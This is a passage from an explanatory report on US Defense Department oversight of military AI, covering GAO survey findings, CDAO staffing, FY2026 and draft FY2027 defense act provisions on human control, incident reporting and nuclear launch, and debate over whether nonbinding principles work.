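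GAO warned that its findings from the ten projects do not generalize to the whole department. The ten are less than 3 percent of the 378 projects that officials had counted by February 2026, and those officials thought the true total was higher. If GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. GAO did not choose them at random, so the uncertainty is even greater than that range suggests.

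At least four projects in this small sample had requirements that did not align with the tenets, so the department cannot claim that every project follows them. Such projects are also unlikely to be very rare. If only 5 percent of projects had this problem, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them about once in 1,000 tries. GAO could by chance have picked unusually weak projects, but respondents were describing their own work, and self-reporting tends to make results look better.

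Because no earlier survey covered the same projects, the sample can't show whether practice was improving or getting worse in 2025.

### Three people in ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is the closest thing the Pentagon has to a permanent office for checking compliance with the principles. A 2023 memorandum on resources gave it ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. That left one person for every 126 of the 378 known projects, although the military services are supposed to do most of the work. The services asked for help, and officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would make it easier to use AI responsibly. The CDAO thought it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring.

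The working council that the 2021 memorandum created did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including their work on the toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others had done. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 pathway were incomplete.

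GAO recommended a charter for the council and a solution to the division's staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. GAO can publish recommendations but can't force the Pentagon to follow them. It had earlier recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the Pentagon partly agreed. As of September 2025, GAO was still waiting for an update on progress since an August 2024 plan.

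### The CDAO's move down the hierarchy

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Michael on 14 August 2025. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, who led the CDAO's predecessor, thought troops would hear a clear message that "this isn't a priority".

Feinberg wanted tighter links between research, engineering and use in the field, and clearer responsibility for large AI platforms. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, rejected the idea that the move had buried the office. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he called it an opportunity "to move much more quickly".

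Mapes may well be right about delivering software, but checking it is a different job. A responsible AI office that wants to delay a project now needs support from an under secretary whose main task is to speed such projects up. Before the move, it could take its objection to the deputy secretary, who has wider duties. The move has an advantage, since checkers who sit close to the engineers hear about faults sooner, but they also need the authority to act on them.

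The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the research under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that this "impeded its influence", and in the 2024 defense act Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could consider doing the same for the CDAO.

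### Delays before Hegseth

Hegseth did not cause all of this. The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, and the rules that should have given the CDAO clear authority were already late. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that a deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a directive on the CDAO's role. Two years after the deadline, both that directive and an instruction setting out AI policy in more detail were still drafts.

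Officials told the DoD Inspector General that the directive needed extensive coordination and that the office that publishes policy was understaffed. The CDAO and the chief information officer's staff both said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role.

GAO cites the directive, so the Pentagon did eventually finish it. But the tenets never became a standing rule of their own. Czyz described them as "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though one the department had signaled people should follow. The Defense Innovation Board had asked in 2019 for formal policy that would last. Biden's officials had four years to provide it, but they left the main text in a form that a later secretary could quickly replace.

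### What Congress has already made law

Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in the annual defense act. The act authorizes military programs and sets rules for the department. Members attach their proposals to it because Congress passes one every year. The 2026 act became law in December 2025, a few weeks before Hegseth's speech.

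| Section | What it orders | Where its force lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security and governance policy for all the department's AI within 180 days | The deadline is law, but the Pentagon writes the policy |
| 1532 | No use of AI from DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | A ban, which the secretary can waive case by case for limited purposes |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models and write a framework for the whole department | The team is mandatory, but the framework's effect depends on its contents |
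| 1535 | A steering committee on the future of AI | The department must create it |
| 6602 | Intelligence agencies track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness | Agencies must track these qualities |
| 6603 | Testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies use | Agencies must develop them |

The ban in Section 1532 is the most binding of these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists exceptions for research, training and evaluation, or for national security work such as counterterrorism. An officer who wants to use DeepSeek because it answers military questions cannot get around the ban through the Barrier Removal Board.

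According to Legis1, a legislative information service, Section 1512 addresses attacks such as poisoned training data and "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. It therefore gives a legal basis to part of Hegseth's vague promise to use AI "securely".

Section 1533 makes part of the 2020 approach a statutory duty. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, the secretary "shall" establish the team, and the team's framework must cover compliance with ethical principles. Hegseth can rewrite those principles, but he can't lawfully cancel the assessment. An official could still meet the requirement with a superficial framework, and probably no one outside the government would have standing to sue over it.

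The act's sections on intelligence include "fairness" among the things agencies must "track and evaluate", according to Tech Policy Press. The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the Pentagon, so it has a legal duty to look at the fairness of its AI, regardless of Hegseth's views on equitable AI. The act also covers waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among its most important AI provisions.

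### The Senate committee's rules for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026 and approved 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions.

The committee tried to make Directive 3000.09's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

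This could be a real change for the drone that searches for launchers. The directive lets senior officials approve a drone that keeps searching after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Under the committee's text, its makers might have to design it to turn back if it loses the link, because a drone that nobody can reach is hard to supervise and harder to stop. The records would restore some of what "traceable" required, and investigators could use them to find out why the drone attacked a fuel truck.

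The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If analysts find a clinic on a target list in time to remove it, the rest of the military can learn from the mistake before it kills anyone. The repository would work only if units reported honestly, and a commander might hesitate to disclose a mistake.

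The committee would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. This is the clearest rule in the draft because it isn't qualified by the word "appropriate", but it covers only the decision. The military could still use AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, or to warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommend a response. The president would then formally decide, with even less chance to check the machine's reasoning than an officer approving a list of trucks.

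Two features weaken the draft. The committee required systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy" as well as international law, so the Pentagon could change part of its obligations by rewriting that policy. It also assigned reliability checks to the independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so it does not oppose these weapons.

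### Rival bills

The committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted this text into the draft, and a rule with support from both parties is more likely to survive a change of majority.

Other Democrats wanted stricter limits. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had their own bills. The Arms Control Association judged the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the competing proposals. The bills the committee did not adopt would therefore be more likely to restrict an agency's searches of purchased data on Americans.

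S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026, defines autonomous weapon systems more broadly than the Pentagon does. It covers any system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement, while the Pentagon's definition uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies targets and waits for an operator to fire could count as autonomous. The bill's definition would cover many systems that don't currently require senior review, including some that nobody considers dangerous.

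### The December 2026 compromise

On 14 July, the Senate's bill got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed to begin debate, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), appeared on 8 December but still needed votes in both chambers and Trump's signature.

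The compromise includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", apparently in response to the reports' removal from the office's website. Other sections cover a repository and regional hubs for testing, an alternative route for testing some programs, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a trial of tools that protect the data in AI systems.

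The titles on procurement and on research and testing contain none of the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, incidents or nuclear launch. Negotiators did not necessarily drop them, because the rules would also fit in a much later title, where the 2026 act had most of its AI provisions for the Pentagon.

Money may constrain the Pentagon more than any of these sections. Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*, reported that the compromise meets Trump's main request but leaves out another $350 billion in mandatory spending. That $350 billion probably includes most of the planned increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Unless Congress provides the money in a separate bill, the group can't buy most of the drones, even if policy allows them.

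Congress can also penalize individual officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, noted that the Senate version contains many reporting requirements and restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The penalty is small, but it falls on the person who missed the deadline, and none of the 2020 principles carries a comparable one.

### Do soft principles change behavior?

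Some people think principles work even without penalties, because they shape what staff learn and what buyers ask for. Others think only a statute or contract makes a difference. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* leans toward the second view and argues that the 2027 act should contain robust guardrails.

GAO's survey offers some evidence that nonbinding principles can influence behavior. Nothing compelled the ten components to create oversight bodies under the tenets, yet nine had done so or begun to. But the survey has no comparison group, and a government-wide effort on AI risks was encouraging similar steps, so some of the nine might have acted without the tenets.

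Nonbinding principles have also become rules that others enforce, which can make the principles worth having. Directive 3000.09 quotes all five of the 2020 principles, the press office's 2025 instruction repeats one of them, and Section 1533 requires an assessment that covers ethical principles. Crowell & Moring expected NSPM-11 to end up in contracts in much the same way.

The skeptics have the better evidence on day-to-day work. For a separate review, GAO asked agencies about collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. Officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to do this because their policies did not require it. Collecting lessons would have been easy, uncontroversial and useful to them. If officials neglect even that without an order, they are unlikely to delay a popular weapon to follow a voluntary checklist.

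The dispute with Anthropic also supports the skeptics. Anthropic could not detect or stop violations of its two limits, yet the Pentagon spent months trying to remove them from the contract and then punished the company for keeping them. This suggests that officials did not feel free to ignore the limits, although Hegseth may have objected as much to a supplier having a veto as to the limits themselves.

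But a formal rule is no guarantee either, and even a statute can be as weak as a memorandum if nobody checks compliance. The Pentagon missed the deputy secretary's deadline for a CDAO directive by more than two years. It also asked for a deep cut to the testing office's funding after Congress had ordered it to request enough money. Congress can respond by passing another law or cutting the Pentagon's budget, but that takes about a year.

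The skeptics are right that someone has to check compliance and that a breach must have consequences, but a contract can provide for both without a statute. For the launcher detector, the Army could specify in the contract that the software may wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of any common type of civilian vehicle. Testers could measure the rate, and the Army could refuse to pay for a detector that flags 20 percent of the local trucks. Someone in the program office would first have to think of asking for that limit, and that is most likely to be a person who has learned what the 2020 principles were for.
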